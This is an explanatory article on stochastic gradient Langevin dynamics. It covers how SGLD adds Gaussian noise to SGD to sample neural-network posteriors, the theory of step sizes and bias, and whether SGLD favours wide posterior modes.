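# Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics and its preference for wide posterior modes

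## What does it mean to sample a model's weights instead of optimising them?

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) fits neural networks and other statistical models to data by adding a small amount of random noise to every step of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. Ordinary training ends at one setting of the model's parameters, whereas SGLD keeps moving and, over a long run, visits many settings, each roughly as often as the data make it plausible. Welling and Teh (2011) proposed it in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* as a computationally efficient way to do Bayesian statistics on large datasets. It has since attracted interest because it should spend more time in broad regions of good parameter settings, which hold more probability than narrow regions of equal quality, and many researchers suspect that broad regions yield models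 that do better on new data.

### Training as descent

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Let θ be the list of all d weights. Given an input, such as a photograph, the network computes a probability for each possible answer. Let p(xᵢ|θ) be the probability that the network with weights θ gives to the right answer on training example i. The loss on that example is −log p(xᵢ|θ), which is zero when this probability is 1, 0.69 when it is one half, and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. The mean loss L(θ) is the average of this loss over all N training examples.

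Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss L. The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step the opposite way. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through all N examples, which is a lot of computation for one small step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) instead estimates the gradient from a minibatch, a random subset of n examples. The errors in these estimates point in no consistent direction and largely cancel over many steps. If the steps also shrink at a suitable rate, the weights settle at a local minimum.

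### The same loss as a probability

Bayesian statistics starts from almost the same function. It needs a prior p(θ), which states how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive; the usual choice is a Gaussian bell curve around zero, a mild preference for small weights. The likelihood is the probability of the whole training set given θ, the product of all the p(xᵢ|θ). Bayes' theorem multiplies prior and likelihood to give the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are in. Taking minus the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

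U(θ) = −log p(θ) − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ|θ)

The posterior over the weights is proportional to exp(−U), where U is the summed loss. The data part of U is NL, where N is the number of training examples and L is the average loss per example. With a Gaussian prior, the rest of U is the weight decay penalty that engineers add in ordinary training.

Running SGD on U therefore finds the peak of the posterior, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) weights. In high dimensions, a draw from the posterior usually lies far from that peak. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues, 2024) shows that for a d-dimensional Gaussian posterior, the squared distance of a draw from the peak, measured in standard deviations, has mean d and variance 2d. With a million weights, practically every draw lies about 1,000 standard deviations from the peak, where U is about 500,000 above its minimum.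 The density is highest at the peak, but there is hardly any volume near it. Real networks have many directions in which the loss barely changes, so the excess in U is smaller than in the Gaussian case, but it doesn't vanish. Sampled weights should therefore fit the training data somewhat worse than optimised ones.

The Bayesian prediction for a new input uses no single set of weights. It averages the predictions of every possible network, each weighted by its posterior probability. Nobody can compute that integral for a large network, so in practice one averages over S draws, as Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, lay out:

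p(y|x, data) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y|x, θₛ)

If three draws of the weights give an answer probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the average is 0.75. A single trained network might have given 0.95, and much of the appeal of sampling is that disagreement between draws lowers the confidence. The error of an average over S independent draws shrinks as 1/√S. A claim that sampling "predicts better" may refer either to averaging many draws or to using one draw as the trained model.

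### Random walks that draw samples

Sampling from the posterior is difficult because Bayes' theorem gives its density only up to an unknown constant, and finding that constant would mean integrating over every setting of the weights. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) avoids this by using a random walk whose long-run visiting frequencies match the target distribution. In the most common version, the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, the walk proposes a move from θ to a nearby θ′. If the proposal is symmetric, the move is accepted with probability min(1, π(θ′)/π(θ)), where π is the target density; otherwise the walk stays at θ. The unknown constant cancels in the ratio. But computing the ratio requires the likelihood of every training example at θ′, so each proposed move takes a full pass through the data.

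Fearnhead and colleagues show how much depends on the size of the proposed jumps, using a walk that samples a one-dimensional bell curve of standard deviation 1. With jumps of scale 0.2, the walk accepts 88 per cent of proposals but moves slowly. Starting from 20, it needs about 300 steps to reach the bulk of the curve, and users discard such early points as "burn-in". With jumps of scale 20, nearly all proposals land where the probability is very low, and the walk accepts only 6 per cent of them. A scale of 2 explores well, with about half the proposals accepted. Movement through the whole distribution, until the starting point no longer matters, is called mixing. Fearnhead and colleagues illustrate how mixing can fail completely with a walk on the corners of two separate polygons that have no path between them. A walk that starts on one polygon never reaches the other, and any split of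 probability between the two is consistent with its rules.

Radford Neal ran MCMC on neural networks in 1995 using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that gives the walk momentum. In 2011, every MCMC method Welling and Teh knew of still needed the whole dataset at each step, and they set out to remove that requirement. Researchers disagree about how much computation sampling still takes. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes MCMC as more faithful to the posterior than its main rival, variational inference, but computationally demanding and sensitive to its settings. Sommer and Rügamer argue that, given a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as the training that came before it. They make this case in a position paper, and the running times they plot come from a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. They also collect results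 on larger models, including an image classifier with 73 million weights and a run that sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights of the language model Llama 3. They say most current uses involve millions of weights.

### Langevin's particle

The walk in SGLD comes from physics. In 1908 the French physicist Paul Langevin applied Newton's second law to a speck suspended in a liquid. Lemons and Gythiel (1997) translated his short note into English in *Paul Langevin's 1908 paper "On the Theory of Brownian Motion"*. Viscous drag slows the speck, while molecules strike it irregularly from all sides. Langevin represented these impacts as a random "complementary force", as often positive as negative, which keeps up the agitation that drag alone would stop. From this he recovered Einstein's result that the mean squared displacement grows in proportion to time and temperature. He also found that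 the motion settles into its steady regime within about 10⁻⁸ seconds.

Langevin's speck felt no other force. Now put it on a landscape of height U that pulls it downhill, and let the drag be so strong that momentum dies away at once. Acceleration drops out, and in suitable units the position θ obeys

dθ = −∇U(θ) dt + √(2T) dW

The left side is the change in position over a short time dt. The term −∇U dt is the downhill pull, which on its own would be gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The term dW represents the molecular kicks. It has an independent Gaussian component in each direction, with mean zero and variance dt. The temperature T sets the strength of the kicks. Over very short times the kicks are much larger than the pull, because √dt is much larger than dt. With T = 1, a slope of 1 and dt = 0.0001, the pull moves the particle by 0.0001 and a typical kick moves it by 0.014.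 But over time the kicks mostly cancel one another, while the pull accumulates.

Two flows change the density p of many such particles. The pull carries them downhill at a rate p∇U, while the kicks spread them from crowded places to empty ones at a rate T∇p. The flows cancel when ∇p = −p∇U/T, which holds exactly when p is proportional to exp(−U/T). This is the Gibbs distribution, and at T = 1 it is the posterior. So a particle that rolls down the summed loss while taking kicks of the right strength samples the posterior without an accept-or-reject step. The match is exact in the continuous equation, but SGLD introduces errors by taking finite steps and by replacing the exact gradient with a minibatch estimate.

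### Notation, and a warning about it

The symbols below follow Welling and Teh, who multiply the gradient of U by ε/2 and add noise of variance ε, or εT at temperature T. This is equivalent to a time step of ε/2 in the equation above. The last column is calculated for a dataset of 50,000 examples, the true posterior, and a learning rate of 0.1, where the learning rate multiplies the gradient of the mean loss.

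| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| U | summed loss: minus log prior, minus log likelihood of all N examples | |
| L | mean loss: data part of U divided by N | U = 50,000 L − log prior |
| T | temperature, the strength of the injected noise | 1 |
| β | inverse temperature on the scale of the mean loss, N/T | 50,000 |
| ε | step size; the everyday learning rate is εN/2 | 0.000004 |

Papers scale these quantities differently, so values of the same symbol can differ by a factor of N. For example, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, write β for what is 1/T here, and apply it to the likelihood but not to the prior. Their β = 1 gives the ordinary posterior. On the table's scale, β = 1 with 50,000 examples would give a distribution 50,000 times hotter, in which the data have little effect.

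### Wide and narrow minima

The landscape U of a neural network has many local minima. Each is a mode, or local peak, of the posterior, and its basin is the region from which descent leads down to it. Welling and Teh's test problem is a small example that models data as a mixture of two equal bell curves, with one parameter for the centre of the first curve and another for the offset to the second. The posterior has one mode where the curves are centred at 0 and 1, and another where they are centred at 1 and 0, which describes the same mixture.

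The Hessian, the d-by-d matrix of second derivatives of the loss, measures the shape of a minimum. Its eigenvalues give the curvature along perpendicular directions. Moving a distance s from the bottom along a direction where the Hessian of U has eigenvalue h raises U by about hs²/2. U therefore rises by 1 after a distance of √(2/h), which is about 0.14 when h is 100 and about 14 when h is 0.01. A minimum is sharp and narrow when its eigenvalues are large, and wide when they are small. When some eigenvalues are exactly zero, which Hitchcock and Hoogland take to be the normal condition of neural networks, curvature no longer determines the volume of good weights around the minimum.

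Researchers suspected that wide minima generalise better, meaning that they give lower error on new data, before SGLD existed. The suspicion grew out of the idea that a good model has a short description. Hinton and van Camp's *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993) argued that networks generalise well when their weights contain much less information than the training answers do, and it controlled that information by adding Gaussian noise to the weights. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994) connected this idea to the shape of the loss landscape, and their journal version, *Flat Minima* (1997), became the standard reference.

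Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define a flat minimum as a large connected region of weights with small error, throughout which the network computes almost the same function. Describing a sharp minimum requires precise values for the weights, while rough values are enough for a flat one. If a weight tolerates an error 100 times larger, its description is about 6.6 bits shorter. By the minimum description length principle, shorter descriptions go with less overfitting. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also connected the idea to an existing Bayesian preference for "fat" maxima of the posterior, those with a lot of probability mass, citing Buntine and Weigend (1991).

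Flat minimum search ran gradient descent, without sampling, on the training error plus a penalty on the number of bits. On a noisy classification task with 200 training points, where no method can get below 9.27 per cent error, ten networks trained the ordinary way averaged 1.22 percentage points above that floor, and ten trained with the penalty averaged 0.08 above it. That is a big gap, but the penalty had also switched off all but one of the hidden units, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of flatness from the benefit of a smaller network. In the first of three attempts to forecast the German stock index, the method scored 43.62 against 43.49 for a form of weight decay, which is a tie. The forecasting networks had eight or nine hidden units, and all of this is thin evidence about modern networks.

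Anyone who expects SGLD to generalise better because it prefers wide minima assumes that the target distribution favours those minima, that a finite run reaches them, and that they predict well on new data. The first assumption depends only on exp(−U/T), so it can be checked by calculation without running the sampler. The second can fail even when the first holds, because a chain that starts in a narrow basin may never leave it, even if one wide basin holds 99 per cent of the distribution's mass. On the third, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber passed on a caution from the physicist David MacKay that more probable weights need not generalise better, since two settings that compute the same function can have different posterior probabilities.

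## How does adding Gaussian noise turn SGD into a posterior sampler?

Welling and Teh built SGLD by combining two algorithms with nearly identical update rules. SGLD takes its minibatch gradient from SGD and its noise from Langevin dynamics, which describes a particle moving downhill under random forces.

### One extra term

Let ĝ be the minibatch estimate of ∇U, the gradient of the summed loss:

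ĝ(θ) = −∇log p(θ) − (N/n) Σ ∇log p(xᵢ|θ), summed over the n examples in the minibatch

The factor N/n scales the minibatch sum up to the size of the full dataset, so that the estimate is right on average. The three updates are then:

| Method | One update | Examples per step | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | θ ← θ − (ε/2) ĝ | n | settles at a peak of the posterior |
| Langevin dynamics | θ ← θ − (ε/2) ∇U + η | N | moves over the whole posterior |
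| SGLD | θ ← θ − (ε/2) ĝ + η | n | moves over the whole posterior |

Here η is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise at every step, with mean 0 and variance ε for each weight separately. As a procedure, in the form that Nemeth and Fearnhead (2019), in *Stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo*, give it, SGLD runs as follows:

1. Choose starting weights θ, a minibatch size n and a list of step sizes ε₁, ε₂, and so on.
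2. Draw n of the N training examples at random, without replacement.
3. Compute ĝ on those examples.
4. Draw a noise vector η with variance εₜ in every direction.
5. Replace θ by θ − (εₜ/2) ĝ + η.
6. Record θ if the chain is past its burn-in, and go back to step 2.

In code, this is ordinary training plus one line that adds noise. The hard part is getting the size of the noise right. With the 50,000 examples and learning rate of 0.1 from the notation table, the noise on each weight should have a standard deviation of 0.002 per step. If a programmer forgets that the posterior depends on the summed loss and sets the noise variance to twice the learning rate, the standard deviation becomes 0.45 and the chain runs at temperature 50,000.

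### Why Langevin dynamics leaves exp(−U/T) unchanged

A particle following Langevin dynamics samples the Gibbs distribution because the downhill flow of probability and the outward spread from the random kicks cancel. The proof uses the Fokker–Planck equation, which Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026) derive in *Lecture notes* by considering where a particle could have been a moment earlier.

Take a large crowd of particles with density p(θ, t), all obeying dθ = −∇U dt + √(2T) dW. In a short time dt, a particle at θ moves by −∇U dt on average, and the kicks give its movement a variance of 2T dt in each direction. All higher moments are too small to matter as dt shrinks. Adding up the arrivals from every possible starting place gives

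∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇U) + T∇²p

Probability is neither created nor destroyed, so the right-hand side is minus the divergence of a current J, the net flow of probability through each point:

∂p/∂t = −∇·J, with J = −p∇U − T∇p

For the Gibbs distribution, ∇p = −p∇U/T, so the two terms of J cancel everywhere and the density does not change. Physicists call this condition detailed balance, meaning that equal amounts of probability flow in each direction between any two neighbouring points.

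The discrete update shows the same balance. Suppose U is the one-dimensional quadratic hθ²/2 with curvature h, so that the posterior is a Gaussian with variance 1/h. In one step of size ε, the gradient term moves each particle a fraction εh/2 of the way to the minimum, which reduces the variance v of the particles by about εhv. The noise adds ε to the variance. These changes cancel when v = 1/h, the posterior variance. With twice the noise variance, they cancel at v = 2/h, the variance of the Gibbs distribution at T = 2.

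The proof relies on the noise being equally strong everywhere. If its strength varies with position, extra derivatives appear in J and exp(−U/T) is in general no longer stationary. The strength of minibatch noise does vary, so it cannot simply replace the injected noise. The proof also assumes that the parameters already follow the right distribution. Convergence from any other starting distribution requires a further condition, roughly that U rises fast enough far from the centre to push distant parameters back, and the equation for J does not show how long convergence takes.

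Helias and colleagues use the result to interpret ordinary training settings in Bayesian terms. If the loss includes a weight decay penalty c‖θ‖²/2, the chain at temperature T samples a posterior with a Gaussian prior of variance T/c. Increasing the noise therefore loosens the fit to the data, and it also widens the prior unless c is raised in proportion.

### Why SGLD can skip the accept-or-reject step

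A computer takes finite steps, and finite steps make Langevin dynamics slightly wrong. The standard cure is to treat each Langevin step as a Metropolis–Hastings proposal. Since the gradient makes the proposal lopsided, the acceptance probability includes the chance q of proposing the reverse move:

min(1, π(θ′) q(θ′→θ) / [π(θ) q(θ→θ′)])

Langevin dynamics with a Metropolis accept-reject test is called the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), and the version without the test is called the unadjusted Langevin algorithm. Nemeth and Fearnhead point out that dropping the test saves little computation if each step still uses the full gradient, which already requires a pass through the data. The saving becomes large only when the gradient is also estimated from a minibatch. The finite step size and the minibatch then both introduce error, and Welling and Teh's central argument is that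 shrinking the step size over time removes both errors.

The minibatch gradient equals the true gradient plus an error with mean zero and variance V. The update multiplies the gradient by ε/2, so the error adds variance (ε/2)²V to each step, while the injected noise adds ε. The ratio of the two is εV/4. With V = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, minibatch noise has 25 times the variance of the injected noise, and the chain behaves like SGD. At ε = 0.0001, the ratio falls to a quarter. As ε shrinks further, the chain behaves like Langevin dynamics with an almost exact gradient. The error from the finite step also shrinks, so the acceptance probability approaches 1 and the accept-reject test can be dropped.

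Small errors do not pile up over millions of steps, though this is less obvious. Welling and Teh group the steps into blocks whose step sizes add up to a fixed small number ε₀. Within a late block, the true gradient contributes a total of about (ε₀/2)∇U, the injected noise adds up to a size of about √ε₀, and the minibatch errors mostly cancel because they are independent. So each block acts like one exact Langevin step of size ε₀. They offer this as intuition, and it omits the small error of a step of size ε₀. Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014) supplied the proof three years later in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, including a theorem that the path of the chain converges to that of the continuous Langevin equation as the steps shrink.

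At the step sizes people use, omitting the Metropolis test can send the chain far off course. Teh and colleagues recall a textbook case, U = θ⁴. Its gradient is 4θ³, so with ε = 0.01 a chain at θ = 20 jumps to −140, then to about +55,000, and diverges. A Metropolis test would have rejected the first jump. *Austerity in MCMC Land* (2013) describes a milder failure in a one-parameter regression whose posterior has a valley with a very steep gradient beside its peak. The injected noise occasionally moves the chain into the valley, and the gradient then throws it far away. Keeping ε near zero prevents this, but then the chain hardly moves.

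### How fast the steps should shrink

Welling and Teh carry over the step-size conditions that guarantee convergence of SGD:

Σ εₜ = ∞ and Σ εₜ² < ∞

The step sizes must have an infinite sum, but the sum of their squares must be finite. After t updates, the chain has covered an amount of Langevin time equal to half the sum of the step sizes so far. With εₜ = 1/t², that sum never exceeds 1.65, so the chain effectively stops at a point that depends on where it started. With εₜ = t^(−0.55), the sum passes 1,100 after a million steps and grows without bound.

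The condition Σεₜ² < ∞ limits minibatch noise, whose total variance over the run is about V Σεₜ²/4. In SGD, a finite total means that the remaining noise shrinks to zero, so the weights settle at the peak. SGLD never settles under the same schedule because the total variance of its injected noise, Σεₜ, is infinite. The usual schedule is εₜ = a(b + t)^(−γ) with γ above 0.5 and at most 1.

Teh and colleagues found that SGLD's step sizes must decrease to zero and add up to infinity, but their squares need not have a finite sum. The best decay exponent they found, γ = 1/3, violates that second condition. With it, the typical error of an average over m steps shrinks as m^(−1/3), compared with m^(−1/2) for ordinary Monte Carlo, so cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many steps instead of 100. At γ = 0.55, the value in Welling and Teh's experiments, the error shrinks as m^(−0.225), and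 the same reduction takes about 28,000 times as many steps. The slower convergence comes from the shrinking step size, with or without minibatches. Teh and colleagues tested the theory on a Gaussian posterior from 100 data points, using minibatches of 10 and exponents from 0.1 to 0.5, and the error fell fastest at about 0.33.

These theorems assume that the gradient pulls the chain towards the centre of the distribution from every distant point, and that neither the gradient nor its minibatch error grows too fast. Teh and colleagues exclude most high-dimensional and multimodal posteriors from their analysis, and these include most of the cases where a preference for wide modes could matter. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) also notes that the assumptions typically fail for neural networks. Even where the theorems hold, their guarantee is for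 an infinite run. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Gradient MCMC Algorithms with High-Order Integrators* (2016) proves consistency for every step-size decay exponent between 0 and 1, but notes that the advantage over a fixed step may be small in large applications, which stop long before the limit.

Welling and Teh note that the chain mixes more slowly as the steps shrink, so they suggest holding the step size ε constant once rejections would be rare. The chain then samples a slightly wrong distribution. For posteriors with a single, strongly curved peak, *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (Paulin and Whalley, 2026) shows that the error is at most proportional to the step size.

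### When does optimisation become sampling?

Minibatch noise dominates early in a run and injected noise dominates later, so SGLD starts out as an optimiser and becomes a sampler without any change to the update rule. To collect posterior samples, one must know when this happens, and Welling and Teh derive a test for it from quantities that training already computes.

Each example has its own gradient of the log probability, called its score. Let Vs be the covariance matrix of the scores, estimated from the current minibatch. The minibatch gradient is N/n times a sum of n scores, so its variance is V = (N²/n)Vs, and the variance it adds to one step is ε²N²Vs/(4n). The injected noise adds ε in every direction. The comparison is least favourable in the direction where the scores vary most, and the variance there is the largest eigenvalue of Vs, written λmax(Vs). Dividing one variance by the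 other gives the sampling threshold:

α = εN² λmax(Vs) / (4n)

The chain samples approximately from the posterior when α is far below 1. With 50,000 examples, minibatches of 100, a learning rate of 0.1 and an assumed λmax(Vs) of 1, α is 25, so minibatch noise has 25 times the variance of the injected noise in the noisiest direction. Reducing α to 0.1 requires a learning rate of 0.0004, which is 250 times smaller. A run with typical settings and a little added Gaussian noise is therefore still in the optimisation phase in its noisiest directions.

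Halving the step size ε lowers α as much as doubling the minibatch size n. Welling and Teh also allow a preconditioning matrix M that multiplies the gradient and sets the noise covariance to match, so that steep and shallow directions each get a suitable step size. The threshold then uses the largest eigenvalue of M^½ Vs M^½.

The same formula shows what sampling costs. For a model that fits well, the posterior covariance Σ is roughly the inverse of N·Vs, because each example adds its share of information. Substituting this into the threshold gives

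ε ≈ (4αn/N) λmin(Σ)

where λmin(Σ) is the posterior variance in its narrowest direction. A random walk with steps of size √ε needs about λmin(Σ)/ε steps to cross that width, which is N/(4αn). So crossing the posterior takes on the order of N/n steps of n examples each, or about one pass through the whole dataset. Welling and Teh admit that their method is "not a silver bullet" for this reason, and recommend it for its convenience.

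Their estimate favors the method because it accounts for only the narrowest direction. Nemeth and Fearnhead work through a two-dimensional Gaussian and find that the narrow direction limits the step size, while the wide one determines how long the starting point continues to influence the samples. If one direction is ten times wider than another, crossing it takes 100 times as many steps. Minibatches can still reduce the total computation. Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026), in *On the computational cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, calculate that full-gradient Langevin needs less computation only when the dataset has fewer examples than about one over the desired accuracy, and then only compared with small minibatches.

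To estimate the posterior average of some quantity f, such as a predicted probability, Welling and Teh weight each sample by its step size:

E[f] ≈ Σ εₜ f(θₜ) / Σ εₜ

A plain average would also converge, but it would give too much weight to late samples, which are nearly copies of one another because their steps are tiny. Weighting by step size favors the samples with the largest steps, which are also the least accurate. This is one reason to discard all samples taken before α drops below the threshold.

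### What Welling and Teh tested

Their first experiment used the two-parameter mixture with its two equivalent modes. They drew 100 data points from Gaussians centred at 0 and 1, each with variance 2, and ran SGLD with a batch size of 1 for 10,000 sweeps through the data, or a million updates. The step size fell from 0.01 to 0.0001 with γ = 0.55. The estimated posterior had both modes and closely matched the true one. A plot of the two noise variances showed that minibatch noise dominated at first and injected noise later. This is consistent with the threshold formula. By a rough calculation, the scores have a variance of about 0.5 in their noisiest direction, so α falls from about 12 to about 0.12 and passes 1 after some 20,000 updates.

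The experiment shows that the sampler works when the posterior has two peaks, but it is an easy case. The two curves overlap heavily, since their centres are 1 apart and each has a standard deviation of 1.4. On typical data of this kind, U rises by at most a unit or two between the modes, so the chain has only a very low barrier to cross. Welling and Teh repeated the run with steps going down to 10⁻⁸, and the average probability that a Metropolis test would have rejected a step fell towards zero, as expected from the argument.

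In the second experiment, Welling and Teh trained a logistic regression, a one-layer classifier, on a9a, a dataset of 32,561 observations with 123 features derived from the UCI Adult census data. They used batches of 10 and a Laplace prior, which favours weights near zero. In each of 50 runs they trained on a random 80 per cent of the data and tested on the rest. The joint probability of weights and data levelled off within 10 sweeps through the training data, and test accuracy within one. They present this as a sign of efficiency, but they did not run SGD for comparison. One sweep is about 2,600 updates, or N/n, the number of steps a chain at the threshold needs to cross the posterior once. Accuracy that levels off sooner than that is evidence of fast optimisation, but weak evidence about sampling.

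The last set of experiments compared SGLD with the corrected sampler, MALA, on independent components analysis, which separates mixed signals into their sources. On 1,000 artificial data points in six channels, with batches of 100, the SGLD chain met the threshold of α = 0.1 after about 10,000 of its 500,000 iterations. Three of the six sources were Gaussian, and independent components analysis cannot in principle tell Gaussian sources apart. As expected, SGLD moved among several modes that mixed these sources, and it did so more than MALA. On recordings of the brain's magnetic fields, with 10 channels and 17,730 time points, SGLD drew 500,000 samples in 800 seconds and MALA drew 100,000 in 9,000 seconds, and their distributions looked very similar.

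SGLD produced each sample more than fifty times faster than MALA, but each sample explored much less of the posterior. Welling and Teh measure how much a chain has explored by the sum of its step sizes. On their schedules, that sum is about 82/N for SGLD and 100,000/N for MALA, less whatever MALA lost to rejected proposals. By this measure, MALA explored about a hundred times more per second of computing. SGLD explored enough to trace the region around its starting point, which came from a standard optimiser, so the good match between the two distributions is a fair test of how well SGLD samples that region.

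Welling and Teh claim that SGLD has "in-built protection against overfitting". They reason that estimating the weights more precisely than the width of the posterior means fitting chance features of the training data. The injected noise prevents this, an effect they liken to automatic early stopping, in which training halts before the fit becomes too close. None of their experiments measures this protection, since none compares the test error of SGLD with that of SGD. They also make no claim about wide modes, and their mixture experiment could not have tested one, because its two modes describe the same model and make the same predictions.

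## How close does SGLD get to the true posterior in practice?

Most practical runs of SGLD use a constant step size and stop after a modest number of steps, so theorems that assume shrinking steps and infinite runs do not apply. The samples have errors from the finite step size and from minibatch noise, and slow mixing keeps them close to the chain's starting point. Smaller steps reduce both errors but slow the mixing further.

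### One weight, worked through

Take again a single weight θ with U = hθ²/2, whose posterior has variance 1/h. The minibatch gradient is hθ plus an error of variance V. One step of SGLD multiplies θ by (1 − εh/2), then adds minibatch noise of variance ε²V/4 and injected noise of variance ε. If the variance before the step is v, the variance after it is

(1 − εh/2)² v + ε + ε²V/4

In the long run the variance stops changing. Setting this expression equal to v and solving gives

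v = (1 + εV/4) / (h(1 − εh/4))

Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh (2015), in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, derive the same formula in different notation for estimating the mean of Gaussian data. The term εh/4 is the error from the finite step size, and εV/4 is the error from minibatch noise.

Suppose h = 100, so the correct variance is 0.01, and ε = 0.01. With exact gradients, V is zero and the chain settles at a variance of 0.0133, a third too large. Now suppose each minibatch holds one hundredth of the data, so N/n = 100. If the model fits the data, the score of each example has variance h/N, which makes V equal to hN/n, or 10,000. The chain's variance then rises to about 0.35, about 35 times the correct value. SGD with no injected noise would reach 0.33, so at this step size almost all of the variance comes from minibatch noise.

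Smaller steps correct the variance but make the chain move slowly. In the table, α is the ratio of the minibatch noise to the injected noise, and the last two columns show how long the starting point's influence takes to fall to 37 per cent.

| Step size ε | α | Variance (should be 0.01) | Steps | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 0.347 | 1 to 2 | under 0.02 |
| 0.0004 | 1 | 0.0202 | 50 | 0.5 |
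| 0.00004 | 0.1 | 0.0110 | 500 | 5 |
| 0.000004 | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 5,000 | 50 |

Fifty passes is an optimistic figure. Even for one weight with one mode, reducing the influence of the starting point to 1 per cent takes about 230 passes, and the equivalent of each independent draw takes about 100 more.

A second weight with a curvature of 1 must use the same step size, so the influence of its starting point takes 100 times as long to fade, or 5,000 passes. If the chain starts at the minimum and runs for 50 passes, its variance along this second direction reaches only 2 per cent of the true value. Short runs therefore make wide directions look narrow, which is a problem for anyone using SGLD to study width.

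### What theory guarantees at a fixed step size

Vollmer and colleagues show that, in the one-weight problem, the chain's long-run average equals the posterior mean at any stable step size. Checking only the mean would therefore not reveal a problem, even when the variance is 35 times too large.

For more general posteriors, they find that the leading error is proportional to the step size, and that the part due to small minibatches grows as N². They also bound the mean squared error of an average over K steps by a constant times

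ε² + 1/(Kε)

The first term is the squared bias, which grows with the step size, and the second is the random error of a finite run, which shrinks as the step size grows. Their sum is smallest when ε is proportional to K^(−1/3), and the typical error then also shrinks as K^(−1/3). A fixed step tuned to the length of the run therefore matches the rate that Teh and colleagues found for the best schedule of decreasing steps.

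Paulin and Whalley's bound, with an error proportional to the step size, requires the gradient error to have a finite fourth moment, which limits how large rare errors can be. If only the variance is known, their bound shrinks as √ε, so a tenfold gain in accuracy needs a step size 100 times smaller. They construct a gradient error that is almost always zero but very occasionally enormous to show that this weaker rate can occur. In one case, the error has a variance of 4 but consists of jumps of 20,000 that come once in 100 million steps. A dataset with a few extreme examples could produce a milder version of this effect.

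Shrinking the step can also make SGLD less accurate when a computer stores the weights in few bits, a common way to save memory. In *Low-Precision Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Zhang, Wilson and De Sa (2022) ran SGLD on a standard Gaussian with 8-bit weights that could take only multiples of 1/8. Rounding at every step adds a variance of up to 0.004, regardless of the step size. At the last step size in the table, that is about 1,000 times the variance of the injected noise. Their chain moved further from the target as the steps shrank. This stopped when they changed the rounding rule so that rounding and injected noise together had the right variance.

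### Why SGLD often behaves like SGD

Practitioners usually fix the learning rate, so ε shrinks in proportion to 1/N as the dataset grows. The posterior variance also shrinks in proportion to 1/N. In the one-weight formula, however, minibatch noise adds a variance of about εN/(4n), which is the learning rate divided by 2n and does not depend on N. More data therefore narrows the posterior without reducing the spread that minibatch noise adds to the chain.

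*The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Brosse, Moulines and Durmus, 2018) proves that for strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped minimum, the Wasserstein distance between the long-run distributions of SGLD and SGD falls as 1/√N, where N is the number of data points. This distance is roughly how far one must typically move samples from one distribution to turn them into samples from the other. For linear regression with one weight, the paper also shows that the distance between SGLD and the posterior does not fall to zero as N grows.

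Their experiments support this. They simulated logistic regressions with two weights and N data points, where N ranged from 100 to 100,000. The distance between the average position of full-gradient Langevin dynamics and the posterior mode shrank in proportion to 1/N, while for SGLD and SGD it levelled off at a constant. They also compared negative log-likelihood, a score for predicted probabilities that penalizes confident mistakes, on test data from Covertype, a standard classification dataset. With many training examples, SGLD and SGD scored almost the same, and both did worse than a version of SGLD with less gradient noise.

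At an ordinary learning rate, SGLD and SGD are nearly the same algorithm, so similar results from the two are weak evidence about posterior sampling. Brosse and colleagues suggest shrinking the step size faster than 1/N, enlarging the minibatch as N grows, or both.

Researchers also disagree about whether minibatches save any computation. Brosse and colleagues cite earlier analyses in which SGLD needs as much computation as full-gradient Langevin dynamics for the same precision, while Majka and colleagues find that SGLD needs less in most cases. The two groups mean different things by precision. In one of their tests, Majka and colleagues estimate the posterior average of sin θ to within 0.001. With 100 data points and batches of 20, the full-gradient method needs 57 million gradient evaluations and SGLD needs 240 million. With 10 million data points, the full-gradient method needs 6.9 billion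 and SGLD needs 400,000. But the posterior in that larger problem has a standard deviation of about 0.00004, so an estimate accurate to 0.001 only has to find its centre, which SGLD does very well. To get the width right as well, the allowed error must shrink as the posterior narrows, and the saving mostly disappears.

### Posteriors with many modes

Neural networks have many minima, so proofs about a single bowl do not apply to them. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky dropped that assumption in *Non-convex learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017) and still proved that SGLD reaches nearly minimal loss after a finite number of steps. *Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization* (2017) works out what their result implies for exact gradients. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of steps is proportional to

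d / (λ δ⁴)

where d is the number of weights, δ is the allowed excess loss and λ is the spectral gap. The spectral gap is the rate at which the slowest-fading trace of the starting point disappears. A small gap means that some part of the distribution, such as a distant mode, fills up very slowly.

The gap λ can shrink exponentially with the number of weights d and with the inverse temperature β, which equals N at the true posterior. If λ is e^(−d), the factor 1/λ is about 22,000 for ten weights and 3 × 10⁴³ for a hundred. These are worst cases, and a particular network may mix far faster. But the theorem gives no way to determine whether it does, so the guarantee is of no practical use for a network with millions of weights.

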